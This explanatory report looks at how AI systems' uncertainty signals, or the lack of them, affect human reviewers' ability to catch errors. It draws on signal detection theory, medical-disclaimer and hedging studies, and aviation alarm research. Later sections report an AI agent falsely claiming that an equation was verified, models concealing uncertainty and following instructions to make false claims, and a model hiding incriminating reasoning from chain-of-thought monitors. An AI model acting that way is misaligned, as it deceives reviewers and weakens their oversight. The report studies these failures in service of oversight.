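# What human reviewers lose when AI systems stop signaling uncertainty

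## How an uncertainty signal helps a reviewer find errors

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch an AI system's output and step in when something looks wrong. A radiologist reads a head scan on which software has marked a suspected haemorrhage. A lawyer reads a contract summary that a language model drafted. Both are *reviewers*, people who can accept, correct or reject an AI system's output before it takes effect. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and the Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human involvement "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

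*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer's work as a loop. The reviewer monitors the outputs, assesses the risk, decides whether to act and, if so, intervenes, which changes what there is to monitor next. Monitoring works only if cues about possible errors are available and the reviewer notices them and reads them correctly. Gaube and colleagues list valid confidence estimates among these cues, along with broken domain rules and outputs that stray from the expected pattern.

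An *uncertainty signal* is anything in a system's output from which the reviewer can learn how likely that particular output is to be wrong, such as a percentage confidence estimate, a graded alarm or the words "I am not sure". A *disclaimer*, such as a line under every answer warning that AI makes mistakes, is not an uncertainty signal because it does not vary with the risk. *Suppressed uncertainty* is doubt that the system has, or could compute, but does not show. For example, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes current language models as typically phrasing answers confidently even where a second attempt might well produce a conflicting one. *Forced uncertainty* is doubt that the system's makers or users make it express whether or not the case warrants it.

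### Why limited time makes doubt useful

Reviewers with unlimited time could check everything and would need no signal. But checking takes time, and saving time is usually why the AI system is there. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models the problem with a piece of classical search theory. If a draft contains an error, the chance of having found it after V minutes of looking is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. A found error costs R minutes to repair. One that slips through costs c minutes later on, often somebody else's. The reviewer who wants to waste the fewest minutes overall should then check for

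V = κ ln(q/q†), with q† = κ/(c − R),

where q is the probability that the draft is wrong and q† is the probability below which checking is not worth the trouble. With the values Lijo uses for illustration (κ = 5, R = 10, c = 600), q† is about 0.85%.

A reviewer needs to know q, the chance that a draft is wrong, which differs from draft to draft. If one draft has a 2% chance of being wrong and another has a 30% chance, a reviewer who knows only the average, 16%, should spend nearly 15 minutes on each. A reviewer who can see both figures should spend about 4 minutes on the safer draft and 18 on the riskier one. According to the formula, both reviewers miss about 1.7 errors per hundred such pairs, but the informed reviewer spends 22 minutes per pair instead of 29.

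Misjudging the error rate also does harm, and underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. On drafts risky enough to deserve some checking whatever the reviewer believes, a reviewer who thinks the error rate is ten times lower than it is saves about 12 minutes of checking and repair per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes once later damage is counted. One who thinks it is ten times higher loses about 7 minutes. Lijo tested part of this on a language model that reviewed AI-written briefs against company filings. When given an error rate ten times too low, the model checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment supports the formula's logic more than any claim about people. Even the AI reviewer did not follow the formula closely, since it usually checked nearly everything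 or nearly nothing.

### Calibration and discrimination

An uncertainty signal can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right, so that outputs marked 80% are right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well the signal separates wrong outputs from right ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains this measure as a bet that, when one right and one wrong output are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

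A signal can be calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, or the reverse. Yona and colleagues give the example of a system that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but give a reviewer no way to tell which answers are wrong. Conversely, a system that is wrong a quarter of the time might attach 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. Those scores are badly misleading as probabilities, but they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that raising every score equally does not change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

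Something close to the first case occurs in practice. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested small classifiers meant to predict when a language model's stored facts from different times would conflict. Their stated probabilities were off by less than two percentage points on average, but their AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Conflicts were rare, and a classifier that gives every case a low probability will look well calibrated when the event it predicts is rare.

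Other common measures can also hide that a signal is uninformative. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the best score reached an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.50 for a rule that labelled every answer correct. The F1-score combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted. Because 81% of the answers were right, the rule had the higher F1-score at the chosen threshold, 0.89 to 0.84, even though it gives a reviewer no help.

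Which property matters more depends on the reviewer's decision. A reviewer who can check only a fixed number of outputs needs discrimination, which puts the outputs in the right order. But the number itself must be roughly accurate if the reviewer is using it to decide whether to check a single output and for how long.

### A thousand outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer has time to check 200 outputs. Assume for now that they catch every error in the outputs they check. The table gives the average result under each of four signals.

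| Signal | What the reviewer checks | Errors found | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 outputs at random | 20 | 80 |
| 200 flags, 60 of them on errors | the 200 flagged outputs | 60 | 40 |
| A flag on every output | 200 outputs at random | 20 | 80 |
| 200 flags, 10 of them on errors | the 200 flagged outputs | 10 | 90 |

Most of the flags that triple the number of errors a reviewer catches are false alarms. Treated as a two-level confidence score, the flags have an AUROC of 0.72, toward the low end of the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found typical in a survey of published results on factual question answering. They are still useful because a flag's *predictive value*, the probability that it is correct, is 30%, while an unflagged output has a 5% chance of being wrong. A reviewer therefore finds six times as many errors in the same time by checking flagged outputs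 rather than unflagged ones.

If every output carries a flag, the flagged outputs have the same 10% error rate the reviewer started with, and the flags give no reason to check one output before another. The same is true if every output carries the word "sure", or an identical and perfectly calibrated note that it has a 10% chance of being wrong. Forcing doubt onto every output and suppressing it on every output are equally useless for choosing what to check, because in both cases the signal never varies. Both are still better than the flags in the last row, which draw the reviewer toward the outputs least likely to need checking.

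A reviewer who uses the whole budget on flagged outputs will miss the 40 errors among the 800 unflagged ones. Only the last column of the table shows this drawback of good flags.

### How suspicious, and how perceptive

An uncertainty signal that never varies can still affect how reviewers judge outputs. Someone who reads "this may be wrong" on every output may start rejecting more of them, including good ones. To describe this effect, a theory has to allow for reviewers making mistakes when they check.

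Engineers developed signal detection theory to measure how well receivers pick out noisy radio signals, and psychologists soon applied it to human perception. It suits oversight because the same measures apply to a person, a machine or the two working together, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using it for people who look for errors in AI outputs. The "signal" in the theory's name is what the observer is looking for, which here is an error, not the uncertainty signal.

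Each decision has one of four results. Rejecting a wrong output is a *hit* and accepting it is a *miss*. Rejecting a right output is a *false alarm*. Accepting a right output is called a *correct rejection* because the reviewer has rejected the idea that it contains an error.

The theory supposes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap: some sound work looks odd and some errors look fine. *Sensitivity* is the reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and its usual measure, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The *response criterion* is how much evidence of error the reviewer needs before rejecting. If H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, F is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects, and z converts a share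 into standard deviations on the bell curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A c of zero is neutral, and a negative c means a readiness to reject.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes two imaginary memory-test takers whose scores can also describe two reviewers. Suppose Reviewer A rejects 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of right ones, and Reviewer B rejects 98% of wrong outputs and 50% of right ones. They distinguish wrong outputs from right ones equally well (d′ is about 2 for both), but B rejects on weaker evidence. A would still look like the better judge on a test with equal numbers of wrong and right outputs, because A would be correct 84% of the time and B only 74%. If they read all thousand outputs from the example, A would catch 84 errors and reject 144 good outputs, while B would catch 98 errors and reject 450 good outputs.

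Confusing sensitivity with the criterion leads to the wrong remedy. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually their criterion has changed but their sensitivity has not, so remedies meant to restore sensitivity do not help. Similarly, radiologists in the 1940s classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they required different amounts of evidence.

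Words attached to an output can shift a reviewer's criterion for rejecting it, even when they add no information about whether it is right. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge recommendations, some with a planted error. They varied the account of the checking supposedly done on each recommendation, and whether each piece of evidence was labelled with the option it described. The models detected at least 99% of the errors however long the account was, but longer accounts led them to reject more correct recommendations. The most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the most detailed one. Labelling the evidence sharply reduced these false alarms but did not eliminate them. The evidence exposing each error was always visible, so the result has little bearing on hidden errors, and it may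 not apply to people. Still, it shows that added text can make an overseer more suspicious without improving its ability to detect errors, and a disclaimer on every output could plausibly do the same to a human reviewer.

A signal that varies lets a reviewer adjust the criterion for rejecting an output. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) states that the best strategy for a person with an on-or-off aid is to use two criteria, rejecting more readily when the system has raised an alert and less readily when it has not. This helps even a reviewer who has time to read everything. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 now reads all thousand outputs, and misses and false alarms are equally harmful. Without a signal, the best single criterion is strict, because good outputs are so much more common than errors, and it catches about 46 errors while wrongly rejecting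 about 16 good outputs. With the 200 useful flags and a separate criterion for each pile, the same reviewer catches about 56 errors and still wrongly rejects about 16 good outputs.

That sum assumes the flags and the reviewer's own impressions go wrong independently. Often they don't, since the reviewer may miss an error for the same reason the software does. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the pair as two partly overlapping sources of evidence and found that the best alert threshold for the machine alone is not the best for the machine and the person together. Designers who tune a signal without accounting for the reviewer can therefore make the joint result worse.

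### When the signal changes how people check

A real reviewer's d′, held fixed so far, depends on how hard they look, which depends partly on the system. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) separates errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. It also describes the British Post Office scandal, in which 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted based on figures from a faulty accounting system that did not use AI. People kept believing the figures despite substantial evidence of error.

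Automation bias is only one cause of *over-reliance*, which means accepting wrong AI output. A reviewer can also check carefully and still miss an error that is hard to see.

Research on alarms distinguishes two kinds of trust in a signal. *Compliance* is acting when the system raises an alert, and *reliance* is not acting when the system is silent. A reviewer shows compliance by checking flagged outputs and reliance by letting the rest through. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) explain in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* that false alarms lead people to respond slowly or not at all, while missed events lead them to keep watching the raw data. In their own experiment, 65 students flew a simulated aircraft while monitoring engine gauges, most of them with an alarm that missed some failures. Every group with an alarm did better on the gauges than the group without one. The group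 whose alarm caught only about 69% of failures did better because it paid more attention to the gauges, and its performance on another task suffered.

Responding to alerts and relying on silence are not fully separate habits. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, varied how trustworthy alerts and silences were. People's willingness to rely on silence depended on how trustworthy the alerts were, but their response to alerts did not depend on how trustworthy the silences were. If that carries over to AI outputs, the needless flags produced by forced uncertainty could both weaken reviewers' response to real flags and disrupt their reliance on silence. A *likelihood alarm*, which has several levels showing how probable the danger is, gives people more useful information than an on-or-off *binary alarm*, but only if they treat the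 levels differently.

People disagree about how to use a system's uncertainty signal. Some think reviewers should see the system's confidence on every case, because expressed doubt invites them to verify. Yona and colleagues take this view for language models. Others expect little from such displays because they think reviewers ignore or misread them. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* similarly observes that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help. A third group would use the signal for *deferral*, passing a case to a person whenever the system's confidence falls below a threshold. They would judge the signal as *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) does, by the share of would-be errors that reach a reviewer and the share of wrong decisions that are processed automatically.

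## What current AI systems say about their own doubt

The clearest evidence that AI systems give fewer warnings than they used to concerns medical disclaimers. There is much less evidence on whether systems have also become less likely to mark the particular answers they get wrong.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models released between 2022 and 2025 said they were not medical professionals or not qualified to give medical advice. The models were given 500 medical questions from patients' common online searches and 1,500 medical images, 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin conditions, with plain prompts such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" The researchers submitted each question and image three times. The share of text answers containing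 such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. For answers about images, it fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025.

The baseline for text comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of its answers about medication safety. The 2025 figure for images is harder to accept, because Sharma and colleagues also report that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers in its answers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images that year. Averaging those rates with the near-zero rates of the other three 2025 models gives about 10%, which is still a fall but a much smaller one.

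The size of the decline also depends on what counts as a warning. Sharma and colleagues left out advice to consult a doctor because it does not describe the model's own limits. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) counted such advice and found that 97% of answers said to consult a medical professional. The study collected 908 answers from four models in July 2025, all to questions that real patients had sent to online doctors.

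Even the use of explicit disclaimers varies with the task. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o attached disclaimers to 11.7% of its answers about mammograms, and the November version attached none. Yet in *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which used a similar definition, GPT-4o attached them to 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten newer models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on back pain. Disclaimers appeared on 82.8% of text answers but 28% of answers about images. So disclaimers became rarer in one careful set of tests but have not disappeared from medical answers in general.

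Medical warnings mostly follow the seriousness of the case, so a reviewer who loses them loses different information from one who loses an uncertainty signal. GPT-4 Turbo's disclaimer rate reached 52% on the mammograms most suspicious for cancer. In the study of patients' questions, the advice to see a doctor grew more forceful as the symptoms grew more urgent. In Lijo's formula, seriousness raises c, the loss from an error that slips through, and so justifies a longer check. But it gives a reviewer little information about q, the probability that there is an error to find.

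*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* directly examined whether disclaimers were linked to errors, using ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful, though ten cases are too few to settle the matter. Sharma and colleagues found that models with higher diagnostic accuracy on images gave fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64), but that correlation compares different models, so it does not help a reviewer identify the bad answers from a single model.

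Sharma and colleagues did not measure whether the models' hedging declined along with the disclaimers, and they recommend that later studies look at it.

### How well hedges track errors

A *hedge* is a phrase such as "I think" or "might" that weakens a claim. Hedges can signal uncertainty because they can vary from one answer to the next. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do so in five open-weight models (models that anyone can download): Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 142 factual questions, once in complete form and once with the subject left out, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompts did not ask the models to state their confidence, and two raters coded any hedges that appeared.

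Hedges appeared on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the unhedged ones. Hedging was therefore a sign of error, but a weak one, since three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge and the AUROC was 0.56.

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, these rates would mean hedges on about 25 wrong outputs and 100 right ones. A reviewer with time for 200 checks could examine all 125 hedged outputs and 75 unhedged ones chosen at random, and would find about 31 errors in total. The useful flags would raise that to 60, but even this weak signal helps the reviewer find about 50% more errors than the 20 found with no signal.

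The calculation assumes that the study's hedging rates also apply to a system that is wrong 10% of the time, although about 44% of the attempted answers in the study were wrong. A more accurate system might hedge its remaining errors less often, if most of them are mistakes that nothing in the system marks as doubtful. The result does not depend on including the incomplete questions. On complete questions alone, hedges appeared on 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of right ones, and those rates also lead to about 31 errors found.

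Plain wording is much weaker evidence that an output is right than a hedge is that it is wrong. In the same example, about 75 of the 875 unhedged outputs are wrong, an error rate of 8.6%, only slightly below the 10% the reviewer started with.

A reviewer would particularly want to see doubt when a question is incomplete. The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest, which required assuming which chief the question was about. Those answers were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Wrong answers included hedges 27.3% of the time for incomplete questions and 22.3% for complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The models stated their assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of the 471 answers.

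Sadi and colleagues tested five models, none of them proprietary, and the results varied considerably. Gemma 4 31B left 60.8% of its wrong answers unhedged, and Nemotron 3 Super left 82.5%. The standing instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging. Hedges were also hard to code. The raters agreed only moderately at first, then reread the definitions and scored that column again. The AUROC of 0.56 is best treated as an estimate for these models when nobody asks them for their confidence.

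### Confident errors in other languages

Most work on hedging uses English, where a given phrase conveys a fairly settled degree of confidence. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Their prompts told the models to include an expression of confidence with each answer and gave ten examples, half certain and half uncertain. Paid annotators sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate and strong, and a classifier trained on their judgments sorted Llama's.

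Strong wording here meant near-absolute certainty, such as "I am 100% sure". GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of its strongly worded answers overall, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The two Llama models were wrong in 39% and 49% of theirs, and neither was significantly more accurate when its wording was strong. Part of GPT-4o's gap between languages comes from differences in its general accuracy, which was 81% in English and 76% in Mandarin on a separate baseline.

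GPT-4o's wording also varied by language, roughly in line with how speakers of each language tend to express certainty. Strong expressions made up 42% of its total in English and 80% in Mandarin, while 59% were weak in Japanese. A reviewer who checked every answer that lacked strong wording would therefore check a fifth of the Mandarin answers and at least 59% of the Japanese ones, although GPT-4o was about equally accurate in the two languages. Any rule that uses wording to decide how much time to spend checking an answer has to be set separately for each language.

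Bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English counterpart. Rathi and colleagues conclude that this cancels out any protection readers might have gained from the models hedging more in Japanese. All three models date from 2024, and the prompts forced them to express some level of confidence, so the percentages don't describe current systems or ordinary conversation.

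### Probabilities, numbers and words

There are ways to estimate a language model's doubt besides reading its hedges. The model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and software can read those probabilities. It can also draw several answers to the same question and measure how far they agree. Neither measure directly gives the probability that an answer is true. If the model could phrase a correct answer in five ways, the answer's probability is split among the five, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, consider both approaches promising but note that reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to compute for language models than for earlier predictive systems. Word probabilities may also be unavailable. The cloud service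 that Sadi and colleagues used had fields for them but returned those fields empty on every call.

A user can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *I-CALM* that, on factual questions with checkable answers, the confidence models reported was reasonably calibrated and stayed stable when the prompt was reworded. The models often answered even when their reported confidence was low. A reviewer who sees only the answer would miss doubt that asking for the model's confidence could have revealed.

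Developers can train for better numbers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a method that uses a reward based on the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. If s is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is (s − y)². For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²,

which is smallest when s = p. Overstating and understating confidence both cost the model reward, so training pushes the stated number towards the true frequency.

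Yona and colleagues found that confidence scores typically have an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85, well above the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues measured for unprompted hedges. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed. If it holds even approximately, the wording reviewers see by default is a much poorer guide to whether an answer is correct than a score software could have computed for the same answer, and the difference is a measure of suppressed uncertainty.

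### Why answers sound surer than they are

One suspected cause is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. Training then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people favour confident answers, the reward model may learn to give hedged answers lower scores.

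*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how five reward models score hedged answers by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A reward model that can do the task should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer last. All five significantly favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%.

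The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging, and subtracted it. The models then favoured direct answers on questions where they could already rank the right answer first, and hedged answers on questions where they could not. They evidently already had information about which questions were doubtful, but a general preference for directness had masked it.

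These experiments measure reward models. Researchers can still only guess how much of a commercial chatbot's confident tone comes from such a bias, because developers' training methods vary and are mostly private. Reward models also don't always favour bold claims. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them vaguer, replacing a few specific claims with many general ones. Reward models chose the vague versions more often than people did and disagreed with the human majority in more than half of these comparisons. A vague answer may be worse for a reviewer than a confident one, since it gives no sign of doubt and contains fewer checkable claims.

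Tests and training rewards add another pressure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that tests scored on accuracy alone reward unwarranted guessing. The arithmetic is short. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, then a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, and guessing beats abstaining however small p is. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, guessing pays only when

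p − k(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > k/(1 + k).

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a 1-point penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a 9-point penalty only above 90%. *Honesty over Accuracy* notes that training on problems with checkable answers commonly gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and proposes deducting points for wrong answers. Zong and colleagues instead state the scoring rule in the prompt, which needs no retraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can abstain when uncertain, so on this view even a model with gaps in its knowledge can avoid hallucinations, meaning confident falsehoods.

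The incentive follows from the scoring rule and plausibly explains how present models behave, but that explanation is still a hypothesis. Sadi and colleagues point out that answering two thirds of the incomplete questions is the pattern the incentive predicts, but they did not test the mechanism. Changing the rule would also give reviewers only limited help. A model trained under a 3-point penalty should abstain below 75% confidence, but it would still give answers at 76% and 99%, and those could look exactly alike. Reviewers would have fewer errors to find but no new way to tell where the remaining ones were.

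Companies can also shape expressed doubt after training, through product design or a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the user usually does not see. The evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model, states that the model follows system prompts that call for false claims more often than recent Claude models do, when it judges those claims to be low-harm. An instruction to drop hedges would presumably work at least as well, but this is an inference from that result.

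Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported for the Guardian that Google plays down warnings that the AI summaries above its search results may be wrong about health. Google says the summaries tell people when it is important to seek expert advice. Developers also have a reason to want fewer caveats. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI counts it as an improvement that the model is less likely to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats" to harmless requests. A drop in the number of caveats does not show whether the missing ones had appeared where the model was more likely to be wrong.

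Sharma and colleagues say that these models are too opaque to attribute the decline in medical disclaimers to any particular design change.

### Abstention and overclaiming in 2026

AI models that know more have not reliably been better at expressing doubt. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, but 15th on the part that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have refused or admitted ignorance.

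Anthropic reports that on factual questions, without access to outside sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and gets a slightly lower net score. This is worse for reviewers than the score suggests, because an abstention shows them which question still needs an answer, whereas they have to find a wrong answer among the right ones.

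OpenAI reported some movement the other way in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations and used an automated judge to label them. Compared with GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted 10% less "concealed uncertainty" and about 30% less misrepresentation of whether work was complete. Both differences passed a lenient significance test with no correction for the number of behaviours examined, so the smaller one in particular could be noise. Together, OpenAI's and Anthropic's results show no single direction for the industry in 2026.

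Signaling doubt matters more when an AI agent reports on a long piece of work, because the reviewer may see little besides the report. In coding work inside OpenAI, the company's monitor found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes overstated its confidence or claimed success it had not achieved, though the overall rate of misaligned behaviour was low. In one case, the agent changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not. The script had been given the known target value, which a reviewer who trusted the word "verified" would have missed. The problem came to light only after someone challenged the claim.

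OpenAI identifies such cases largely by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning it writes before and between actions. Doubt that is missing from a final report can still appear there. This may not last, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its chain of thought contains and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

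## The view that reviewers should see the system's confidence on every case

People who want reviewers to see a confidence figure on every case argue that an average across all outputs cannot show which ones are wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, argue that people in high-risk work trust automated aids too much or too little partly because they know how reliable an aid is overall but not how reliable it is at a given moment.

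Knowing the system's average accuracy can even make a reviewer's decisions worse. Suppose an aid that chooses between two possible answers is right 70% of the time. A reviewer who always follows it will also be right 70% of the time. One who overrides it in 30% of cases to match its error rate, but can't tell which answers are wrong, will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, describe a similar habit in people who respond to alarms, who tend to match how often they act to how often the alarms are true.

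An aid's reliability can also change while people are using it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people need to readjust their reliance when a system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information. A display that changes with the system might prompt that readjustment, which a reliability figure that reviewers learned in training cannot do.

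### An icing aid that was right 70% of the time

The main evidence for this view comes from research on aircraft icing. Ice changes how an aircraft flies in ways that pilots find hard to sense. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a system that would use a neural network to estimate those changes from measurements of the aircraft's own behaviour. The network did well in simulation, but long waves of rising and sinking air, 8 to 24 kilometres from crest to crest, could mislead a system of this kind because they can reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice. An estimate made in calm air would therefore deserve more trust than one made among such waves, and a single reliability figure would hide the difference.

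Pilots also could not easily check such an aid themselves. Bragg and colleagues report that 93% of the 386 airline pilots who answered a survey detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots cannot always see surfaces such as the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back), particularly at night.

Sarter and Schroeder tested how pilots handle icing advice that is sometimes wrong. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a *status display* showing where the ice was, and one had a *command display* recommending a response. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time. Mistaking one location for the other is dangerous because recovering from a tailplane stall takes nearly the opposite actions to recovering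 from a wing stall.

Accurate information helped the pilots with either display, but inaccurate information left them worse off than pilots with no aid, especially when the display gave commands or the type of icing was unfamiliar. Bragg and colleagues report stall rates from the experiment of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

Those figures show how much a case-by-case signal could help. If they held for all the icing approaches, and the aid was right on 70% of them, pilots with the aid would have stalled about 39% of the time, more often than pilots without it. The aid would have needed to be right about 83% of the time for the two groups to stall equally often. But if the aided pilots had known when the information was wrong, and had flown those approaches as the unaided pilots did, they would have stalled about 22% of the time. This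 is a rough upper limit on the benefit, since no real signal is perfect and the approaches with wrong information may have been harder for other reasons.

The first remedy the researchers proposed was to change the display format. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable to commands in high-risk fields such as medicine and space flight unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues think commands can be appropriate when a pilot has to act at once, even at the risk of a wrong action. A status display lets the pilot choose the response, which presumably gives the pilot another chance to notice that something is wrong, but it does not show how much to trust the diagnosis.

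### What pilots did when they could see the aid's confidence

McGuirl and Sarter tested whether it would help pilots to see the changing confidence of an aid, based on a neural network, for detecting and handling ice. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches with the aid in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw its confidence updated continually, including how it had changed over time.

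The pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better, and they were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it was not working.

The reversals are the result most relevant to finding errors. If a pilot follows wrong advice and the aircraft fails to recover, the pilot has a second chance to catch the mistake. But the pilot has to judge whether the advice was wrong or has not taken effect yet. Low or falling confidence would suggest that it was wrong, while an overall reliability figure would not help the pilot decide. The experiment shows that pilots made more reversals, but this explanation of why they did so is an inference.

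The comparison group makes the result more convincing. Both groups knew that the aid could be wrong. One also had a figure for how often, which amounted to a disclaimer with a number in it, but it did worse than the group whose information varied. The participants were also instructor pilots, who are much closer to working reviewers than the students in most such experiments.

Even so, all 840 approaches came from just 30 people. The task also gave unusually quick feedback. A pilot learns within moments that a response is failing, but a lawyer who accepts a wrong contract summary may hear nothing for months. Reviewers who never see the result of accepting an output may therefore not get the benefit that came from reversing a bad decision. They would have to use the confidence figure before deciding, with no other sign that something was wrong.

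### How a likelihood alarm works

A likelihood alarm shows confidence case by case, but more coarsely than the pilots' display. It modifies the binary alarm, which goes off when evidence of danger passes a single threshold. Designers often set that threshold low so that the alarm misses almost nothing, but many of its alerts are then false. People respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. A likelihood alarm keeps the low threshold and adds one or more higher ones. Evidence that only just passes the lowest threshold might produce a yellow warning, while evidence that passes the highest produces a red alarm. The total number of alerts stays the same, but the red ones are true much more often than the yellow ones.

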